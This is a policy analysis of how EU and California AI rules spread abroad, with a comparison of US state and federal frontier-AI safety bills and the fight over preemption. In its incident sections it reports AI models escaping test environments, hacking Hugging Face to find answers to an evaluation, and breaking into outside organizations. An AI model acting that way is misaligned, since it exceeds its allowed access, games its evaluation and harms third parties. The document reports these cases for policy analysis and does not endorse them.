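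Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU's AI Act was likely to have a worldwide effect on medical devices and other products that already had to meet EU safety rules, but unlikely to have one on government uses and credit scoring, whose markets are mostly regional. For general-purpose models, which the first draft of the Act barely covered, they considered a worldwide effect "likely for some", depending on whether the final law included them and whether compliance required changes to training. They also expected companies that complied with the EU's rules to lobby for similar ones elsewhere, and warned that heavier burdens could slow launches in Europe.

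The part of the forecast about high-risk uses is still untested. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that the first major amendment to the Act came into force in the summer of 2026. The amendment postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. IT Brief UK reported that the Act's transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine, took effect without those delays. Siegmann and Anderljung expected such rules to have at most a weak effect abroad, since a company can limit the notices to European users.

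### Who signed the EU code

Most of the evidence so far therefore concerns general-purpose models. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice, written by independent experts, that offers their developers a standard way to meet their duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most powerful models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

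Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, it said that it "supports AI safety" but objected to other parts of the code as harmful to innovation. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the AI Act. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either.

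These signatures are weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because they are promises to a European regulator and do not show that anything changed elsewhere. xAI had published a draft safety framework months before it signed. It accepted only the chapter closest to what it was already doing and refused the other two.

Smaller developers have reacted less visibly. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and found few explicit references to the Act. Developers who mentioned it mostly claimed to comply or passed responsibility to whoever used the model, and some wrote that the Act did not apply to them. Developers can comply without mentioning the law, so the search is a limited measure of their behavior.

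### Safety frameworks

Publishing a framework is the duty most likely to spread, but the practice is hard to attribute to a law because the leading developers had frameworks before the laws passed. Anthropic published one in 2023, and others followed after a 2024 summit of governments and companies in Seoul. In SB 53, as reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset for testing legal compliance, California's legislature found that major developers had "already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". But it complained that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

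The laws could still change what the frameworks contain and whether a company can abandon them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, although what counts as a violation is unclear. The fines make voluntary commitments enforceable, but they also give companies a reason to commit to less.

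Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, followed 710 commitments through successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. Seventy-five percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. The developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, just under half of all changes were weakenings. In one case, Google DeepMind's definition of a dangerous level of AI research ability gave doubling the rate of progress as an example, but the company later dropped the number.

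Zhu also found that for 64 percent of the changes, the company's account of the revision identified the change only partly or not at all. This share was 60 percent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent for the five after it, although the law requires developers to justify material changes publicly within 30 days. Weakenings made up 78 percent of the changes to existing commitments before the law and 72 percent after it. With so few revisions, these differences mean little, but they are not evidence that the law improved disclosure or reduced weakening. Weakening was already common before the law took effect, so fear of fines is unlikely to be the main cause. The classification depends heavily on judgment, and only Zhu and language models checked it.

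Anthropic gave the clearest response to SB 53. In December 2025 it became the first major developer to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It published a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its older voluntary policy, which it presented as its answer to one of the law's key requirements. Zhu found that the framework's promise to explain material updates within 30 days follows the statute almost word for word, so Anthropic probably would not have written that promise without the law.

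Anthropic then loosened its voluntary policy. In the 2026 revision, 56 of 86 material changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to the compliance document. Zhu counts a relocation as a weakening because readers of the policy can no longer find the commitment. But California may be able to enforce commitments in the compliance document, whereas Anthropic could drop those in its own policy at will. The law may therefore have strengthened some commitments even as Anthropic weakened others.

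Meta's conduct suggests that California's rules influenced it more than Europe's did. Meta refused to sign the EU code, but its 2026 framework added 57 commitments, more than any other revision that Zhu traced. SB 53 applied to Meta by then. Zhu did not examine why Meta added the commitments, and the company may have had reasons other than SB 53.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there is little evidence on whether developers follow their frameworks, partly because there are no standard external audits.

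### Testing before release

A company usually tests a model once for all markets. But a duty to evaluate is a process standard, so a regulator needs the company's records or access to the model to check compliance.

Before either law applied, the developers with frameworks had already promised to evaluate their models, so most of their testing cannot be traced to a rule. Some of it clearly goes beyond the rules. SB 53 does not require outside evaluation, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluation organization, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). Meta took part although it had refused to sign the EU code.

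Companies can give one government access to a model and refuse another, and European officials had uneven success in getting access. In 2026 the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told lawmakers that talks with Anthropic had not produced access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. She could only hope that Anthropic would honor its commitments under the code if it released the model to the public. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that the agency, ENISA, waited five months for Mythos but received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release in September. Signing the same code did not make the two companies' conduct uniform.

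ENISA began testing Mythos after the EU's enforcement powers took effect in August. Those powers may have helped it get access, but 30 members of the European Parliament had been pressing for access since May, and Anthropic had agreed in principle in June.

### Incident reports and the research exemption

Incident reporting is the easiest duty for developers to limit to one jurisdiction. SB 53 generally requires a developer to report a critical incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The EU code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reports to the AI Office, depending on the harm. A report to California or the AI Office does not inform people in other countries unless the recipient or the company passes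 it on.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face in search of answers to an internal evaluation. Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that Claude models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. The incidents did not trigger California's reporting duty, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and became public because the companies chose to disclose them.

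Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, request access to them and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The unit responsible had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The unit then sent its first formal requests for information, which covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

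On December 6, 2026, the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Commission may lack authority over the two incidents. Under Article 2(8), which Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, discusses in a legal memorandum, the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. Lawyers have argued that this exempts both incidents because they happened during tests.

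People familiar with the Commission's plans, however, told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The Act's preamble also calls for measures across a powerful model's "entire" lifecycle, which would mean little if duties began only at release. Apollo Research argues that a company puts a system into service when its own staff start using it, so the exemption ends then, even if no customer ever gets the system. That argument would bring internal use under the Act, but it applies less clearly to the July incidents, because the models were being evaluated.

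Faegre Drinker identifies one of the two models in the OpenAI case as GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more powerful unreleased model. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would be hard to apply to it, since the exemption covers only what happens before a model reaches the market.

MLex (2026) reported that some lawmakers and legal experts think the Act needs changing to cover models still in testing. If the exemption does cover such tests, the EU cannot use the Act to influence testing elsewhere, because the Act does not regulate that testing even within the EU. OpenAI says it has isolated its research systems more strictly and expanded monitoring during training and evaluation. Those measures may protect people everywhere, but OpenAI adopted them after its own accident, and no law clearly required them.

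### Training data and delayed products

Since August 2025, the EU has required providers of new general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and found only five by January 12, 2026. None came from a major provider, although several major providers had released updated models since the rule took effect. They faced little immediate risk of a penalty, because the AI Office could not begin enforcement until August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

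Developers responded faster to California's law on training data, AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted statements, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). OpenAI's page cites the section of the California code that it responds to, so it was clearly written for that law. Europeans can read these statements too, but they learn little from them. OpenAI's is short and general, and Google's covers all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube, in one brief text.

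California's quicker result does not show that it has more influence than the EU. California asked for much less than the EU's six-page template, and a vague paragraph takes almost no effort to write. Even so, xAI challenged the California law in court, arguing that disclosure would expose its trade secrets.

A company can avoid a rule about content or data by keeping a product out of the market, at least for a while. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in most of the world in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July, after talks with the Irish privacy regulator. In June 2024 Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and released them the following spring. Under its 2024 license for Llama 3.2, Meta let people and companies based in the EU use the text-only models but not the ones that could interpret images.

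These cases fit the forecast of slower European launches, but they provide little evidence about the AI Act's effects. All of them came before its duties for general-purpose models began, and the companies mainly blamed privacy law, competition law or regulatory uncertainty. They also show how a strict rule can fail to spread, since Americans received the original product while Europeans received a reduced one or waited.

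### Requests to accept another regime as compliance

*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from OpenAI to Governor Gavin Newsom, proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it had signed the EU code or a similar framework, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI sent the letter on August 11, 2025, the month before California enacted SB 53. The company had just announced that it would sign the EU code, and it already worked with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models.

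Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that the requirements California was considering would only duplicate similar ones already in the code. He added that federal testers have security clearances and expertise that a state lacks, and that inconsistent rules would burden American companies while Chinese ones ignored them. He also asked the state to exempt small developers. In a post about the letter, OpenAI said that large firms can absorb compliance costs that young companies often cannot.

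The point about expertise is good for testing, especially where it involves classified information about weapons, but much weaker for disclosure. The code has developers send their frameworks to the AI Office, and SB 53 has them publish their frameworks, while an agreement with CAISI creates neither duty. Lehane's comparison also supports both sides of the argument, because if the two sets of requirements were nearly the same, a company that met the EU's could meet California's at little extra cost.

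The blogger nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, called the request "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that a company picks whichever regime suits it best. The letter's wording supports that reading. A developer could qualify by signing the code or by making a federal agreement, so the easier of the two would set the level in California. The state would also have accepted the signature even if the company broke its promises or the EU weakened its code. With cars, by contrast, California had come to accept federal compliance only if the federal standards were as strict as its own.

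SB 53 as enacted allows a narrower form of recognition, in which California's emergency office may accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. This removes duplicate paperwork without letting a company choose a weaker rule.

Anthropic (2025) also preferred a federal rule to a patchwork of state laws, but it endorsed SB 53 that September because it did not expect Washington to act in time. OpenAI supported the law only after Newsom had signed it. In August 2026, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI calls its approach "reverse federalism",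 in which states adopt compatible protections that later become a national standard.

Siegmann and Anderljung had expected companies to ask for wider rules once they were complying with strict ones. OpenAI's request is similar, but the safeguards it wanted to extend were ones it had adopted after its own accident rather than ones the EU had imposed. It said that the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a law would place similar burdens on its rivals. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra requirements could protect established firms from smaller competitors but might still be needed as models grow more capable.

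## AI safety bills in US states and Congress compared

State safety laws for AI developers have begun to resemble each other, as OpenAI assumes in its idea of "reverse federalism". Legislatures in New York and Illinois have passed bills closely related to California's SB 53, and several provisions of the main federal bill come from SB 53. The successive texts show which requirements became stricter as they spread and which legislators gave up to reach agreement.

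### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 is less strict than an earlier California bill. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down, hire outside auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't require a shutdown capability or outside audits, and it usually gives developers 15 days to report an incident. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The framework duty applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

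New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill than the law it became. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 forbade a company to release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass deaths. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought most of it into line with California's law. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. They also changed the test for which companies the act covers, from spending on computing power to California's threshold of $500 million in revenue.

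New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a higher fine for repeat violations, both stricter than California's terms. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

New York's law is stricter than California's but much weaker than the bill New York's legislature first passed. Whether California's law raised or lowered New York's requirements depends on what Hochul would have done without it. California's milder model lowered protection in New York if she would otherwise have signed the original bill, but it helped the state get any rule at all if she would have vetoed that bill, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047. She demanded large changes, so she probably would not have signed the original bill, but she might have accepted a version between it and the final law.

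In the spring of 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which includes the outside audit that California and New York had left out. By July, the sponsors of the main federal bill were listing SB 315 among the state frontier-safety statutes.

The deadline, the repeat fine and the audit requirement all became stricter after California acted, without a federal minimum to force the change. That is some evidence against a race to the bottom, but it comes from only three states, all large and all with Democratic governors. Most states have no law of this kind, but the one-version account explains why that may matter less than it seems, since people in Texas can also read a framework published for California.

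California's law also bars the state's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Federal proposals with no standard attached

The first federal proposals would have removed state rules without replacing them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, then voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to strike it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were promoting similar language again by November.

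The proposed federal moratorium would have made American law more uniform by preventing states from tightening their AI safety requirements until it expired. It would have left developers with no binding safety duties beyond general law, so it was less strict than SB 53 would soon be.

President Trump then tried to reach a similar result without Congress. His executive order of December 11, 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that the order displaces no state law by itself,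 but it puts pressure on states by threatening lawsuits and withholding money.

In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with it. EPIC objected that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Colorado is the best test so far of whether such pressure works. Its 2024 act covered AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and did not deal with catastrophic risk. The Justice Department and xAI sued, and before any court ruled, the legislature replaced the act with a law based mainly on notices. Governor Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements."

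Colorado had already postponed its act in 2025, before the executive order, because businesses and the governor complained about its cost. The lawsuits may have sped up a change that was coming anyway. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), however, reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning.

### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would impose federal safety duties in exchange for preempting state law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's requirements on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that would check developers' safety work.

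The preemption clause was limited to three years but was very broad. According to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of any AI model. States could still regulate what happens once a model is in use. The words "continue in effect" meant that existing laws such as SB 53 would have stopped applying to development. The clause covered all models, while most of the new federal duties applied only to the most advanced ones.

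The draft set stricter requirements than California's law for the largest developers. It was probably laxer for everyone else, because states could not have regulated how smaller companies develop models. Because of the three-year limit, states could legislate again in 2029 or 2030 if Congress let the federal standard go out of date.

The draft satisfied neither side. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". A leading House Democrat also undercut the draft, and Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as torn between compromising with Republicans and seeking much more sweeping regulation. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favors light technology regulation, argued in *Compromise Necessary but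 Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) that Congress could not preempt state AI laws without a bipartisan bargain, even with every branch of the federal government involved.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more sponsors from each party. By September it was still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

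The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts companies into three tiers, and companies in the higher tiers must also meet the requirements of the tiers below. Any company that has trained a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents. A "large" developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual outside audit of its compliance. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department.

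Much of this closely follows California's SB 53, including the duty to justify a material change to the framework within 30 days and the quarterly summary of risks from internal use. The federal bill goes further in several places.

California's SB 53 requires a company to describe in its framework how it handles certain risks, but lets the company decide what is good enough. The federal bill would add minimum requirements for frameworks, which a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set and review every year. This would limit how far a company could avoid SB 53's fines by promising less in its framework.

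The federal definition of an incident is also wider. SB 53 counts the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) or a loss of control over a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, California's law did not require the company to report it. Under the federal definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report within 72 hours, although the bill does not define "loss of control" and the company might have argued that a test that went wrong does not qualify.

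Fines would be higher in most cases under the federal bill. The maximum is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A company that filed an incident report 30 days late could owe up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California and $1 million to $3 million in New York.

The table compares the main terms. It includes the bill that Senate negotiators were discussing in September, for which no text existed.

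| | Incident deadline | Outside audit | Maximum fine | Power to stop a model | Floor or ceiling for states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No | $1 million per violation | No | Neither |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed | 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million | No | Neither |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yearly for large developers, and a further assessment at least every six months for the largest | $1 million per violation per day | Yes, for up to 45 days and then in renewable periods of 90 days | Ceiling on three subjects (Trahan's November revision makes it a floor) |
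| Senate negotiations, September 2026 | No text | Disputed | No text | Yes, before release | Ceiling |

The FRONTIER Act provides for two kinds of outside review. An annual audit would check whether a company did what it promised in its framework, and a verification organization would assess whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate. No state law now in force requires an assessment of adequacy. The verification organization would have access to staff and unredacted records, and it would have to warn the government within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favorable finding no longer held.

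It would apply a looser test than the word "acceptable" suggests, because risk mitigation passes if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and the assessors put the chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 percent. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. Few aircraft or nuclear regulators would accept a 1 percent chance of disaster on that reasoning, and nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well.

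The bill also does not expressly require a company to make the corrections that the verification organization recommends. The company must say what it intends to do, and the organization gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The Commerce Department could make some corrections mandatory by regulation. Verification organizations would be immune from lawsuits over a disaster except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, so their main reason to be careful would be the risk of losing their license. The department would have to revoke the license of an organization whose approved models turned out to be unsafe, unless the organization had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it.

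Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary can act before making a full finding. A company that disobeys faces fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. No state law now gives officials this power. Section 8 also limits the federal government, because it is the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary does not have to use the power, even after a verification organization has warned of a risk.

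On these terms the July bill, the FRONTIER Act, is stricter on paper than any of the state laws, except that it lacks the June draft's protection for employees who report violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gives whistleblowers no avenue to report a violation. That slightly overstates the problem, because any member of the public can use the bill's confidential channel for incident reports. But as the essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out, an employee who used the channel could still lose their job afterwards. California's SB 53 protects such employees, and the federal bill probably leaves that protection in place, since it preempts rules about disclosures by developers, not by their staff.

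### Section 9 and the state laws already in force

Section 9 sets the bill's ceiling on state law. No state may "adopt or enforce" any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning disclosure of how they manage catastrophic risk, outside audits of that work, or incident reports. States keep their general laws, their rules for the people and companies that use AI, their laws protecting minors, and control over their own purchases.

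Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act would survive depends on the meaning of "new", which the bill does not define. If it means adopted after the federal act, California could go on enforcing its law but could not tighten it. If it means going beyond what federal law requires, California could enforce only duties that the federal act also contains. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office suggests the state laws would be displaced, since it describes the clause as aimed at closely related statutes and names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples.

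A court would start from the text and give little weight to one office's summary. California could argue that the June draft included the words "continue in effect" and that the sponsors removed them. The federal government could reply that a ban on enforcing laws makes most sense if it covers existing laws. The sponsors' aim seems clear, but courts could take years to settle what their clause means, and until then developers would not know which duties they owed.

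If the clause displaces existing laws, it does so immediately, while many of the federal duties take effect later. For example, if the July text became law on January 1, 2027, the day New York's act takes effect, the clause could displace that act before many of the federal duties applied.

- **January 1, 2027.** States lose their power over the three subjects. Developers must publish a report with each new model.
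- **June 30, 2027.** The Commerce Department must have a channel ready for incident reports and must have issued its minimum requirements for frameworks.
- **January 1, 2028.** Large developers must have published frameworks and hired outside auditors.
- **A year after the department licenses the first verification organization.** The largest developers must have hired one.

For up to a year, no government could require a company to have a safety framework. Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but could weaken them without penalty. Under the 2016 chemicals law, by contrast, states lose most of their authority over a substance only as the federal agency acts on it. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of AI developers, asked Congress to prevent the gap by keeping state laws in force until their federal replacements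 are ready.

The ceiling also bars state incident-reporting rules for any AI model, whereas the federal reporting duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not require the maker of a smaller model to report a theft of its weights, and no federal rule would require it either.

But section 9 does not mention laws that forbid a dangerous release, such as the ban that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which required no disclosure, audit or report. Under the bill's text, a state that could not require more detail in a safety report could apparently still prohibit the model's release. It could not require a license, because the clause covers approvals that a developer must obtain before release. A company would certainly argue in court that a state ban conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency power, and it might win. Still, the ceiling covers only the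 functions that the bill itself performs, which leaves states more room than the June draft did.

Regulators can later tighten some parts of the law but not others. The Under Secretary can raise the minimum requirements for frameworks and audits by regulation, and a later official can lower them again, as has happened with federal car standards. The thresholds that decide which companies are covered can only go up. If better methods let a company train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, only Congress could extend the law to it. The June draft's three-year limit has also been removed. California has no equivalent of the waiver that lets it exceed federal car standards.

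Enforcement would also shift towards the federal government. State attorneys general could request the reports that developers file and could sue to enforce the act. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's case would stop, and it would resume only if the federal case ended without a decision on the merits. How strict the law is in practice would therefore depend heavily on whether the administration in power wanted to enforce it.

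### The November revision and the Senate

On November 19, 2026, about two weeks after elections that gave Democrats control of the House, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. Her press release, excerpted by Targeted News Service, promised the full text later. According to Broadband Breakfast, the summary calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal act but override weaker ones.

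The change fits the political account of how federal rules are made. In July a Republican House was unlikely to pass a bill that left the states free to go further, so supporters of strict rules had reason to accept a ceiling, but they had less need to after the election. The timing is only suggestive, though, because safety and consumer groups had been pressing Trahan for a narrower clause since June.

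An article in Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". The answer could matter a great deal. New York's maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million and the federal maximum is $1 million a day, so New York's is higher for a violation that lasts one or two days and the federal one is higher for a violation that lasts a month. Congress could compare the laws term by term, in which case a 72-hour deadline would replace California's 15-day one, but California's whistleblower protections would stay. Or it could compare them as wholes, as the Clean Air Act does for California's car standards, which would let a state relax one duty to strengthen another. Under a term-by-term test, the revised act could raise but not lower requirements in the states that have laws now, and any of those states could still tighten them.

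*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report of September 11 that senators were meanwhile negotiating a different bargain. The talks involved John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their bill would place a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a release it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. In exchange, the bill would override state laws.

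A duty of care would go beyond any state law now in force. SB 53 requires a company to describe its precautions and follow them, but under a duty of care a court could find the precautions themselves inadequate. The duty can also become stricter without new legislation, because the standard of reasonable care rises as better methods become available. A power to block releases would be stronger than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders if the government could use it before any danger was imminent. Both would depend on details that the negotiators had not agreed on, especially who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers must work with government experts. Cruz had canceled a committee session on the subject before the August recess and said in September that the committee might hold one.

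Another Republican senator, Marsha Blackburn, has proposed a bill that would place a duty of care on developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users and require regular risk assessments, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The bill's full name includes the goal of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos", so it is another proposal in which Congress would impose new duties in exchange for uniformity. Republican leaders sought uniformity through the 2025 moratorium without offering anything in return.

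### The arguments over preemption

The White House argues that fifty sets of rules will slow American companies. Trump wrote in November 2025 that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung reports, and the administration's legislative framework of March 2026 asked for one that is "minimally burdensome". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". The framework asked for both uniformity and light regulation, but a national standard can also be strict. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act also defended their bill as a way to avoid a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

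Developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have mostly asked for a single federal standard. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the meantime, whereas OpenAI asked California to count federal or European commitments as compliance. Their objection to a patchwork of rules is weak for testing, because a company can test a model once and show the results to every regulator. It is stronger for paperwork. A developer could owe reports on one incident to California within 15 days, to New York within 72 hours and to the EU on another schedule, each with its own definitions, while its engineers are trying to contain the problem.

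The FRONTIER Act offers a way to reduce duplicate reporting without a federal ceiling on state requirements. A company would file one report with the Commerce Department, and any state attorney general who asked would receive a copy. If states accepted that copy as meeting their reporting rules, as SB 53 already allows California to do, most of the duplication would disappear, and states could still require more audits or impose larger fines.

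State officials from both parties have opposed preemption. In 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress against the ten-year moratorium, and 17 Republican governors asked Senate leaders to drop it. Their main complaint was that Congress would block the only governments that had acted and offer no standard of its own. That objection was decisive against the moratorium but is much weaker against a bill that requires more than the states do. The remaining objection to such a bill is that Congress and the Commerce Department may not keep it up to date. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, criticized the June draft as a federal ceiling, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

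Consumer groups split once the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause. Public Knowledge, a technology policy group, opposed the June draft because it would have barred states from even light rules on transparency and evaluation. After the July bill limited preemption to the catastrophic risks that the act itself regulates, the group called it the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It accepted a ceiling that left child safety, privacy and consumer protection to the states and came with binding duties for developers, but nothing suggests that it had changed its mind about ceilings in general. EPIC has remained more skeptical, and it is unclear from Broadband Breakfast's coverage whether even a floor would satisfy it.

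Several safety groups also viewed the July text more favorably than the June draft. *What They're Saying*, another release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, collects their reactions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the July text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", but said it still had flaws. Nat Purser of AVERI had been worried by the June draft and was reassured by the narrower preemption and the auditing provisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a youth-led advocacy group that had supported the state bills, thought the July text was meaningfully better than the draft but left important issues unresolved.

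Trahan's office chose these quotations, so they overstate the agreement. Some of those quoted also have an interest in the result. Fathom, whose chief executive praised the bill, has long promoted independent verification organizations, whose services the act would make compulsory. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which was not quoted, recognized the improvement but still listed preemption among its objections.

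The hacking incidents in July led some of the bill's supporters to ask for more. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, sought a committee vote in September and new language on containment, meaning measures to keep models inside their test environments. The July text had been public for only a month. Under a federal floor, California could have added a containment rule while Congress debated. Under section 9, the state could have required containment, because it is not one of the three subjects, but could not have made developers report on it or let an auditor check compliance.
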